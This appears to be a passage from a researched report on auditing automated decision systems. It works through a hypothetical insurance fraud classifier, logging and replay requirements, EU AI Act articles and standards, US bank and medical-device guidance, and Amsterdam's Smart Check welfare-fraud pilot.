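The last two columns are the false positive and false negative rates. Abstaining removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatments that wrong predictions caused, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken an abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it was not. They also rated the cases as slightly harder. Among clinicians who had never used such tools, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points, compared with 2 points among the others, but the study was too small to compare these groups formally.

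The study is good evidence against assuming that a referral has no effect on reviewers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, whereas the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments, which was almost the same in both groups. The study was also a survey, where the stakes are lower than on a hospital ward.

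*AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* estimates that one way of sharing liver scans between AI and radiologists would cut the radiologists' workload by 54.5% without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity. The estimate comes from a simulation, so it does not account for any change in how radiologists read the scans they receive, which affects how much weight to give it.

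*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes an AI in real use that sent 1,345 extra cases, 12.4% of the total, to senior readers for another look. The readers called back 55 women and found 11 cancers. They read about 90% of the extra cases at least as fast as a routine mammogram, and dismissed over half after looking at the woman's earlier images, which the AI had not considered. The extra reading added about 6% to the workload. In a simulation, a stricter setting would have referred 896 cases and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers. The readers did not simply follow the AI, perhaps partly because they had information the AI lacked.

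A Swedish trial suggests that a well-designed division of work can save time overall. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that the trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44.3%. AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it cannot show how much abstaining alone would contribute.

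The insurer's investigators would need more time. If 2,000 of the 5,000 declined claims would have been flagged anyway, the other 3,000 would add 47% to the 6,400 investigations a month. Rushed investigators might fall below 70% accuracy, the point at which referral stops helping. To check, the insurer could have its most experienced staff re-examine a random sample of final decisions, whether made by an investigator or the classifier, and apply the binomial test to the errors they find. The resulting certificate would cover the decisions customers receive.

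## What makes an automated decision auditable, and what the rules ask

A certified error rate describes thousands of decisions at once. A customer whose insurance claim was refused wants to know whether that one decision was right, and has little reason to take the insurer's word for it. A decision is auditable if an independent party can use records and access to the system to reconstruct it and test what the organisation claims about it. The organisation has to do most of the preparation before any dispute, because it can't go back later and record what the classifier received.

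The organisation's claims also have to be specific enough to test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rate differed between racial groups. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for each group. The two sides reached opposite conclusions because they applied different definitions of fairness.

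The insurer could face a similar dispute. Suppose 10% of claims in one region and 2% in another are fraudulent, and the classifier flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones in both. An honest customer runs the same risk of investigation in either region, but 83% of flagged claims are fraudulent in the first region and only 48% in the second. An auditor cannot say whether the classifier treats the regions equally until somebody decides which of these rates has to match.

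### How auditability differs from similar properties

Transparency, explainability, reproducibility and accountability can all make an audit easier or more useful. But a system can have any one of them without being auditable, and it can be auditable without having all of them:

| Property | Meaning | The property without auditability | Auditability without the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can see how the system works | The insurer publishes its model but does not record which version scored which claim | Only an appointed auditor may see the model and the records |
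| Explainability | Someone can give understandable reasons for a label | The rule is "flag every claim above £5,000", but clerks overwrite the original amounts | An auditor checks a neural network's logged decisions and counts its errors, though nobody can describe how it combines the features |
| Reproducibility | The same input gives the same result again | The program never varies, but the insurer has deleted the inputs | A language model varies between runs, but the log contains the answer that the insurer acted on |
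| Accountability | Someone has to answer for the decision and put it right | The insurer compensates everyone who complains and investigates nothing | An auditor proves an error that nobody has a duty to correct |

Explainability matters less for an audit than one might expect. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) observes that nobody can explain how many AI systems work well enough to prove them safe. Bisconti and Galisai would rely instead on tests, statistics and structured arguments that link each claim to its evidence. A customer may still want reasons for a score, but even an accurate explanation of it does not reveal that the program misread the form.

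Bisconti and Galisai also propose a looser definition of reproducibility, which requires the measured properties to stay stable but not the outputs to be identical. A tester would measure a baseline with random seeds and software versions fixed, then vary the conditions as they vary in real use and report how much the results change. By this standard, two laboratories could disagree about individual claims as long as both found a false negative rate near 10%. If each tested a different set of 1,000 fraudulent claims, their rates would often differ by one or two percentage points from sampling alone, so the standard has to specify how large a difference is acceptable.

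### Following one disputed claim

Suppose a customer claims £1,250 for a stolen camera in March. The classifier flags the claim, an investigator refuses it, and in September the customer takes the dispute to an independent auditor. A complete record would look like this:

| Record | In this case | What the auditor could not check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | Scans of the form and receipt, 21 March | Whether the insurer changed any details later |
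| Features and preprocessing version | Policy age 0 months, code version 14 | Whether the program read the form correctly |
| Model version | The model fitted in January | Which model made the decision |
| Score | 0.52 | How close the claim was to the threshold |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Whether the label follows from the score |
| Label and action | "Fraudulent", sent to an investigator | Whether the system followed its own rules |
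| Human decision | Refused on 2 April, with name and reasons | Whether a person weighed the evidence |
| Later outcome | Police found the thief in August | Whether the decision was right |

The auditor notices that the customer has had the policy for four years, although the recorded policy age is zero. The preprocessing code had counted from the latest renewal, three weeks before the claim. When the auditor enters the correct age and reruns the January model, the score falls to 0.31. Without the mistake, the insurer would have paid the claim immediately.

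The result would be misleading if the insurer had kept only its current system. Suppose it refitted the model in May and raised the threshold to 0.55. The new model scores the uncorrected claim at 0.44 and labels it honest. An auditor who saw only this result might conclude that the insurer had ignored its own classifier in March.

The log also needs to record the investigator's part in detail. Suppose it shows that the investigator's screen displayed "new policy" in red, and that the investigator closed the case after four minutes, giving the age of the policy as the reason. The investigator had repeated the program's error instead of checking it, but an entry that said only "reviewed by a person" would have suggested that the safeguard worked. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss this kind of failure, because many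 serious errors come from unclear roles and poor oversight.

The same bug will have affected customers who never complained. If the insurer stores a record for every claim, the auditor can correct the policy age in all of March's records and rerun them. Suppose 6,000 of the claims came from recently renewed policies and the correction changes 180 labels. The insurer then knows which customers to contact. If it had stored records only for disputed claims, it would have fixed only one case.

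An auditor also has to be able to trust the log. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, with synchronised clocks and a reliable record of who did what. One common method uses a hash function H, which turns any record into a short fingerprint that changes if the record does. Each entry's fingerprint includes the one before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

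If someone changes the March score, every later fingerprint stops matching. The insurer could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider. The method cannot show that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or that the program logged every claim. The auditor can check for missing entries by comparing the log with an independent record such as the insurer's payments.

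### Auditing the whole component

The camera claim shows how one decision went wrong, but an auditor needs more than individual records to judge whether the classifier is good enough for its job. The insurer also has to state where the classifier may operate and how many errors are acceptable. It might limit the classifier to motor, travel and phone claims from customers in one country, and accept a false negative rate of at most 12% and a false positive rate of at most 3%. Meeting these limits proves very little if the insurer set them after seeing the results. Bisconti and Galisai want organisations to state the conditions under which their performance figures are valid, and to decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation.

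To test the error limits, the auditor needs a random sample with true labels. In the earlier example, the insurer investigated 500 randomly chosen claims a month that it would otherwise have paid, and found about 32 frauds in a year. This implies a false negative rate of about 10%, but the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 13%, which isn't enough to confirm the 12% limit. At the same rate of sampling, the insurer would probably need about two years of data to confirm it.

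The auditor should choose the sample or watch the random selection. An insurer that picks the cases itself could leave out difficult ones, perhaps unintentionally, by excluding claims with incomplete files.

The last requirement is a log of alarms and responses. If a drift monitor raised an alarm about phone claims on 4 June and nobody opened it until 19 August, the classifier's error rate alone would not reveal the delay. The log should also include any alarms that staff dismissed, with their reasons, and any change to the alarm thresholds. Without a record of threshold changes, an organisation could make its monitor less sensitive, and an auditor could take the small number of alarms as a sign that the classifier had few problems.

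Vadlamani and colleagues want to turn this kind of audit into continuous statistical monitoring. An organisation would write each requirement as a measurable limit, estimate the risk that the deployed system violates it, and update the estimate as new data arrive. For a classifier whose cases change from month to month, this is more suitable than a single inspection at launch. But their position paper does not establish how well such audits work in practice. They also note that safety requirements are often much vaguer than fairness requirements, which makes it harder to know what to monitor.

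### What queries alone can establish

Many outside auditors can only send inputs to a system and read its answers. Vadlamani and colleagues call this black-box access and list it as typical for independent researchers and users. Regulators and appointed auditors usually get partial access, for example to documentation or logs, while a company's own staff may see everything.

Queries are good for testing how a system behaves today on inputs the auditor chooses. An auditor could submit pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's postcode, count how often the labels differ, and measure the flip rate by sending each claim again. If the service is open to the public, the auditor doesn't need the company's permission to do this.

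An error rate measured with such queries can differ greatly from the one customers experience, because an auditor without the company's records has to guess the operational profile. In the earlier example of motor and travel claims, an auditor who sent equal numbers of each would measure an error rate of 4.5%, although the classifier was wrong on 2.4% of the insurer's real claims. The auditor also needs the correct labels, which the system does not supply.

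Queries can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a programmer left in a rule that flags every customer whose policy number ends in 7314. If an auditor submits 1,000 claims with random policy numbers, the chance that at least one triggers the rule is about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 claims, and a single extra flag would hardly stand out among thousands of others. An auditor who could read the code might find the rule in minutes.

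A company may also treat an auditor differently from an ordinary customer. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected an emissions test and polluted less during it. An online service could likewise identify an auditor's account. The auditor can guard against this by comparing the answers with logged decisions about real customers, which again requires more than query access.

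No set of queries made in September can establish what happened to the camera claim in March, because the answers do not contain the stored input, the threshold in force at the time or the investigator's reasons.

### Why replay fails with a hosted model

If the insurer runs its own classifier, an auditor can usually repeat an old decision. The insurer keeps the fitted model, the preprocessing code and the software library versions, and the auditor uses them to rerun the stored input. The new score should be almost identical to the logged one.

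An insurer that uses a language model hosted by another company doesn't have the model file. If the provider updates the model or retires the old version, the auditor's request goes to a different model from the one that made the decision. The label that comes back then doesn't prove the log true or false, because the change of model could explain a mismatch, and two good models agree on most claims.

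Replay is uncertain even if the provider keeps the model version fixed. Suppose two runs of the same model disagree on 5% of claims, about the rate Ayyagari measured for two of the four judge models, and one logged label in 1,000 is false. If the auditor replays 100,000 claims, about 5,000 will get a different label because of run-to-run variation and 95 because the log is wrong, so fewer than 2% of the mismatches will come from false entries. Since flips tend to be concentrated in a small share of cases, the auditor can run each mismatched claim another ten times and look more closely at those that get the opposite of the logged label every time. But if the provider has changed the model since March, repeated runs cannot separate false entries from claims on which the two versions consistently disagree.

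The insurer should therefore log the model's complete answer when it arrives. It can also keep a fixed set of, say, 1,000 claims and submit it to the model every week. A sudden rise in disagreement with earlier answers would indicate that the model had changed, and roughly when. A better but more expensive solution is a contract that requires the provider to keep the old version available for as long as customers can dispute decisions.

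European law partly requires this for systems it classifies as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a regulation that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. The article does not specifically mention old versions, so a buyer should include them in the agreement.

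### Privacy and cost

The records most useful to an auditor are often the most sensitive. A claim file can contain an address, bank details and a medical report, and the insurer would have to keep it even for people who never dispute a decision. Anyone who broke into the log would get all of it. EU data protection law still applies to records kept under the AI Act, and it generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need.

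The insurer can reduce the risk by storing names separately from the rest of the record and by restricting who can reconnect them. It could also keep scores and features for several years but delete the scans sooner. The auditor could then have discovered that the program misread the age of the camera owner's policy only if the customer had kept the documents. If the log kept a fingerprint of each scan, the auditor could confirm that the customer's copy was the same file.

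Deleting data makes discrimination audits particularly difficult. An auditor needs to know people's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups. The amended AI Act allows providers to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A later auditor could therefore read the justification but might be unable to repeat the test.

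Labels cost far more than storage. If the scans for one claim take up 2 megabytes, the insurer's 1.2 million claims a year need 2.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. At £200 per investigation, checking 500 extra claims a month to get labels would cost £1.2 million a year. Bisconti and Galisai warn that repeating a full evaluation after every change can also be prohibitively expensive. They want standards to distinguish what an organisation can monitor continuously, what it should test periodically, and which changes require a formal reassessment.

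The appropriate retention period depends on how late a problem can surface. The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The camera owner's complaint came six months after the claim, so an insurer that kept only the minimum might already have deleted the evidence. A draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, takes a more sensible approach to irreversible harm, requiring organisations to keep logs until they can identify the harm and its source. (CEN is one of the bodies that write European standards.)

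### Records and evidence in current rules

An organisation can satisfy some rules by keeping records, while others ask it to show that the system performs well. The main European and American rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it asks for | Evidence under noise or shift | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs | None | Binding for high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance | Both, but without a required level | Binding for high-risk systems |
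| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring throughout the system's life | Evidence from actual use, so including any shift | Binding for high-risk systems |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Testing, validation and monitoring | Recommended in general terms | Not enforceable |
| US draft guidance on medical devices, 2025 | Testing before sale and plans for monitoring | Recommended | Not binding |

Most of the AI Act's requirements for classifiers apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III, such as hiring or law enforcement, and safety components in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system whose intended purpose is not listed in Annex III cannot be high-risk under that annex. A listed system stays in the high-risk category even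 if a person reviews its output.

The insurer's classifier is probably not high-risk. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not checking motor, travel or phone claims for fraud. The insurer might still adopt the same practices because it expects complaints, but the articles below would not require it to.

### The AI Act's three relevant articles

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring and let users monitor the system's operation. The law lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified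 it. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute notes, the Act does not specify which data to record.

A system could comply with Article 12 and still leave the camera owner's question unanswered, because none of the listed purposes is to reconstruct a decision for the person it affected. The draft logging standard treats a system as traceable under Article 12 if an authority or provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose. A classifier can meet both conditions and still be wrong about the claim.

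The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closer to requiring reliability. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. In principle, this covers both operational noise and distribution shift. Since the technical documentation has to demonstrate compliance, the provider needs some evidence that the system can handle both.

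The article does not specify how much noise or shift the system must withstand, or how far its error rate may rise. When the gang began inventing lost phones, the insurer's false negative rate rose from 10% to 35%. Few people would call that consistent, but they could disagree about a rise from 10% to 13%. The wording also seems to concern overall performance rather than individual labels. On a literal reading, a system that was right on 92% of cases in every run could satisfy it even if 6% of people got a different decision each time.

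Providers therefore have to choose their own limits and defend them. Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system. These statements give an auditor specific claims to test. Article 15 does not prescribe a way to measure robustness, although the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

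Article 72, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after release, throughout the system's lifetime, and to evaluate whether the system still complies with the requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. A reliable evaluation would need true labels, since unlabelled data cannot reveal every decline, but the article does not explicitly require them. It also does not specify a sample size or a time limit for noticing a problem.

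The Commission was supposed to adopt binding rules on the contents of monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended law instead calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Guidance will probably be easier to update, but it gives authorities less to enforce.

### When the European duties begin

Articles 12 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* and *Article 15*. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a system in service before the new dates comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An organisation could therefore run an old classifier for years without meeting the requirements, even if the cases it receives have changed completely.

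Sources disagree about when the monitoring duty in Article 72 starts to apply. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in one group of Annex I products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 for the rules on high-risk AI in Annex I products and lists no earlier date for monitoring. If the earlier date is right, the duty has little practical effect so far, because providers have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

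The rules for some products may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. In those cases, it may limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which cover logging and robustness, among other things. The overall level of protection must not fall, so a manufacturer might still have to do equivalent work under another law.

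### Standards are mostly unfinished

Technical standards are meant to turn words such as "appropriate" into requirements a company can test. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that disputes compliance.

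Only one such standard for the AI Act was available in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June. The legal presumption took effect on 14 October, when the standard was cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286 describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures a provider uses to develop and oversee its AI. An auditor could use it to check whether the insurer had a process for investigating alarms, but following good procedures doesn't guarantee that a particular classifier is accurate on blurred receipts.

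Standards on logging, accuracy and robustness are still in preparation. The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the final version on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard took as long, providers of Annex III systems would have about three months to use it before their duties began.

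The numbering of the other drafts has changed. In November 2025, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed accuracy and robustness together as part 2 of the series. DIN, the German standards institute, now lists accuracy as part 4 in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project that began on 4 August 2026. Its entry for part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title, but the description is about transparency. It is unclear from these listings which part will cover robustness, so anyone who cites one of the drafts should give its subject and date as well as its number.

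The accuracy standard may come too late for the first deadline. DIN dates the draft of part 2 to January 2027, sixteen months after that project began. At the same pace, a draft on accuracy would appear in December 2027, when the first high-risk duties apply. The draft could come sooner if the committee reuses earlier work, but national bodies would still have to comment and vote on it. CEN and CENELEC have already missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the whole set. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman also asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

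Even finished standards may not include an acceptable error rate. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard can define how to test robustness but cannot set one threshold for every field, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They would leave the thresholds to additional standards for each sector. This division seems right, but until the sector standards exist, a provider could follow a well-designed test and have no official threshold to compare the result with.

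### Guidance for American banks

American bank regulators have long had detailed expectations for statistical models. In April 2026 they replaced their main guidance, SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) mainly covers the development, use, validation and monitoring of models, as well as governance and products from outside suppliers. Validation includes outcomes analysis, which generally means comparing a model's predictions with what happened. A bank that followed this advice for a fraud classifier would produce much of the evidence an auditor needs. The guidance applies to complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, so a fitted classifier would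 normally qualify, but a simple rule that flags every payment above a fixed amount would not.

The guidance doesn't create enforceable standards, and the OCC says supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. A bank that replaced its fraud classifier with a language model could therefore move outside the guidance, even though its decisions would be harder to replay. The regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of these systems.

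### Guidance for American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers test a device on data representative of its intended patients, report results for relevant subgroups and describe how they will monitor performance after release. These recommendations address the problem hospitals had with the sepsis model, whose performance varied considerably from site to site. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, but a manufacturer that ignores it may have to persuade the agency in some other way that its device is safe and effective.

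In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including how to detect changes over time and respond to them. Hospitals would have to supply much of the data, because a manufacturer can log every score its device produces but usually depends on the hospital to find out which patients became ill.

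## Does auditability require reliability?

With a complete log, an auditor can show that an insurer was wrong to refuse a camera claim last March. Whether the same log supports any conclusion about next March's claims also depends on how the classifier behaves. One could argue that nobody can audit an unreliable classifier in any useful sense:

1. An audit examines some decisions in order to support claims about others.
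2. The examined decisions are good evidence about the others only if the classifier treats relevantly similar cases alike and the later cases resemble the examined ones.
3. Noise and distribution shift that nobody has measured undermine one or the other of these conditions.
4. An auditor can therefore vouch for a classifier's future decisions only if the organisation has put a limit on its instability or monitors it.

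The argument is roughly right, but it claims too much at almost every step.

### Audits of past decisions

Many audits draw no conclusions about cases the auditor hasn't examined. The auditor of the camera claim needed the stored form, the January model and the investigator's notes. How the classifier would have scored other claims didn't matter. An auditor who reruns all of March's records doesn't need to generalise either, because no claims are left unexamined. Even if the insurer had chosen its labels by tossing a coin, an auditor with good records could reconstruct every decision and show which ones were wrong.

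Other audits select cases deliberately. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms from nine government organisations, then assessed each against a framework of basic requirements. This is a sensible way to look for serious problems. The findings about these nine don't depend on how other algorithms would perform, but they can't show what share of all government algorithms would fail, because the nine are not a random sample.

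The argument therefore applies only to audits that somebody wants to rely on later, as when a buyer chooses a fraud classifier or a regulator decides whether a hospital may keep using its classifier.

### Sampling an erratic classifier

Consistency matters less for estimating average error rates than the argument implies. Two classifiers might each mislabel about 500 of 10,000 claims. One mislabels every claim with a foreign-currency receipt and no others. The other has a 5% chance of mislabelling any claim, whatever it contains, and may give a different label on a second run. An auditor who checks 1,000 claims at random will find about 50 errors in either case and can estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The second classifier's randomness doesn't invalidate the estimate, because the auditor checks the labels that customers received.

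The difference appears when the auditor wants to say something about one particular claim. With the first classifier, the auditor would notice that all 50 errors involved foreign receipts, and the insurer could search its files for the other 450. With the second, a correct label on one customer's claim is no evidence about an identical claim from a neighbour, beyond the general 95%. (This classifier is easier to repair, though. If its errors are independent between runs, a majority vote over three runs would be wrong on only about 0.7% of claims.)

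It can also be hard to decide which cases are alike. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, a philosophical article about arbitrary decisions in hiring and lending, distinguish two readings of the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. It might require an organisation to apply its rule in every case, which a computer program normally does, or it might require the rule to give the same result to people who are alike for the purpose in question. A tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets are alike for a widget factory but not for a men's basketball team. On the second reading, inconsistency is a form of inaccuracy, because a factory program that selects only one of them is worse at its job than it could be.

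An auditor who compares recorded features can test only whether the program applies its rule uniformly. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, point out that in one standard census dataset, 95% of people have a combination of recorded features that occurs among both high and low earners. A program could give identical records the same decision and still be wrong about many of these people.

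Even with random sampling, an audit's error estimate applies to later cases only if they resemble the examined ones. A sample from March measures March's error rate, including the effect of noise. If the noise and the claims stay the same, the estimate will still hold in June, even if nobody measured the noise separately. It may not hold if the insurer buys new scanners in May or a gang starts filing false claims for lost phones. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after release, partly because users react to the system's outputs. Fraudsters who learn which claims the insurer pays will send more of them, so the classifier's decisions can cause the shift that makes its audit outdated.

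### Weak classifiers in dependable systems

An unstable classifier can also be part of a stable system. Suppose the share of honest claims that an insurer's classifier flags varies from 1% to 6% between months, but investigators always clear 95% of the honest claims they receive. The insurer then wrongly finds fraud in 0.05% to 0.3% of honest claims. If it has promised only to keep this rate below 0.5%, an auditor can confirm the promise by testing the investigators, even if nobody knows why the classifier fluctuates.

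Human review reduces the need for a stable classifier, but the auditor would still need evidence that investigators stay accurate in a bad month, when the number of flagged claims almost doubles. The promise also doesn't cover missed fraud.

### Reliable and auditable are separate properties

A classifier can have either property without the other:

| | Outsiders can audit it | Outsiders cannot audit it |
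|---|---|---|
| Reliable | A classifier with a steady 2.4% error rate, full logs and access for auditors | The same classifier after its owner deletes the logs and refuses access |
| Unreliable | A program that is wrong about a third of claims, with a full record of each | The same program without records or access |

Deleting the logs doesn't change any label, and keeping them doesn't correct one.

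Outsiders often can't tell whether a closed system is reliable. According to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), municipalities across the Netherlands used algorithms to estimate who was likely to commit welfare fraud, and the authorities kept nearly all of them from journalists and researchers, citing privacy and intellectual property. Rotterdam agreed to share the outline of its algorithm and accidentally sent the training data too. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the journalists found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, and that the city eventually suspended the system. Some of the other cities' algorithms may have worked well, but outsiders had no way to confirm it.

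### Smart Check before the pilot

Amsterdam took the opposite approach with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers normally made this selection, and the city hoped the model would flag fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. The model calculated a score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city also chose a type of model that let staff see how each feature affected a score.

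The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened next. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. For the first version, Lighthouse Reports published these figures:

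| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also more practical because it requires true outcomes only for flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate in the third row also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order.

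The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the table's sample probably contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than the city's usual workload.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training cases. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. In new tests, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

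In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, submitted before the pilot, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The claim remained after an update in September 2025, although the entry marks the algorithm as out of use. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had told the city to stop the experiment in March 2022.

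### What changed on live applications

From June to August 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It increased the number of investigations, but the applications it flagged were hardly more likely than before to need investigating. The bias also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

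Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation. The correction for label shift shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications deserved investigation, that the scores were well calibrated on the training data, and that nothing else changed. The odds that an application deserved investigation would then be about 0.075 times the odds implied by its score. An application at the threshold of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, and the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to select only applications with at least a 56% chance. The true figures could be quite different, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and some of their flags were wrong.

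The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

The city discovered the problems because it had planned to check flagged applications and compare wrong flags between groups. It is less clear how well the city could compare the model with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which would have made a direct comparison impossible.

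Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the decision in autumn 2024, but the register gives September 2023 as the algorithm's end date.) The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The city treated a lack of evidence as a reason to withhold approval, as the suitability filter does.

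Human review did not solve the problem. According to the register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision, so nobody could lose benefits because of the model's label alone. But the city also wanted to protect people from needless investigations, in which officials can demand bank statements and visit homes, and the number of investigations still rose.

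Outsiders could audit much of this. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so journalists at Lighthouse Reports wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, returning only the totals. The tests showed that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city had not examined. The arrangement required some trust and had limitations. The city could not recreate how it had split the data into training and test sets, and some of its new results differed from those it had published.

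Smart Check was therefore unreliable but largely auditable. The case also supports part of the original argument, because a careful test on applications from 2021 and 2022 did not predict what happened in 2023.

### One error repeated everywhere

Creel and Hellman think consistency can itself do harm. In their view, an arbitrary decision by one employer does not normally wrong the applicant, because employers have no duty to be good at choosing employees. If one manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, everyone else can apply elsewhere. But a program that many employers use can reject the same person at all of them. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring tools. Even separate programs may make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on the same data.

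A government can have this effect on its own because residents cannot apply elsewhere. According to the Pulitzer Center article, Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

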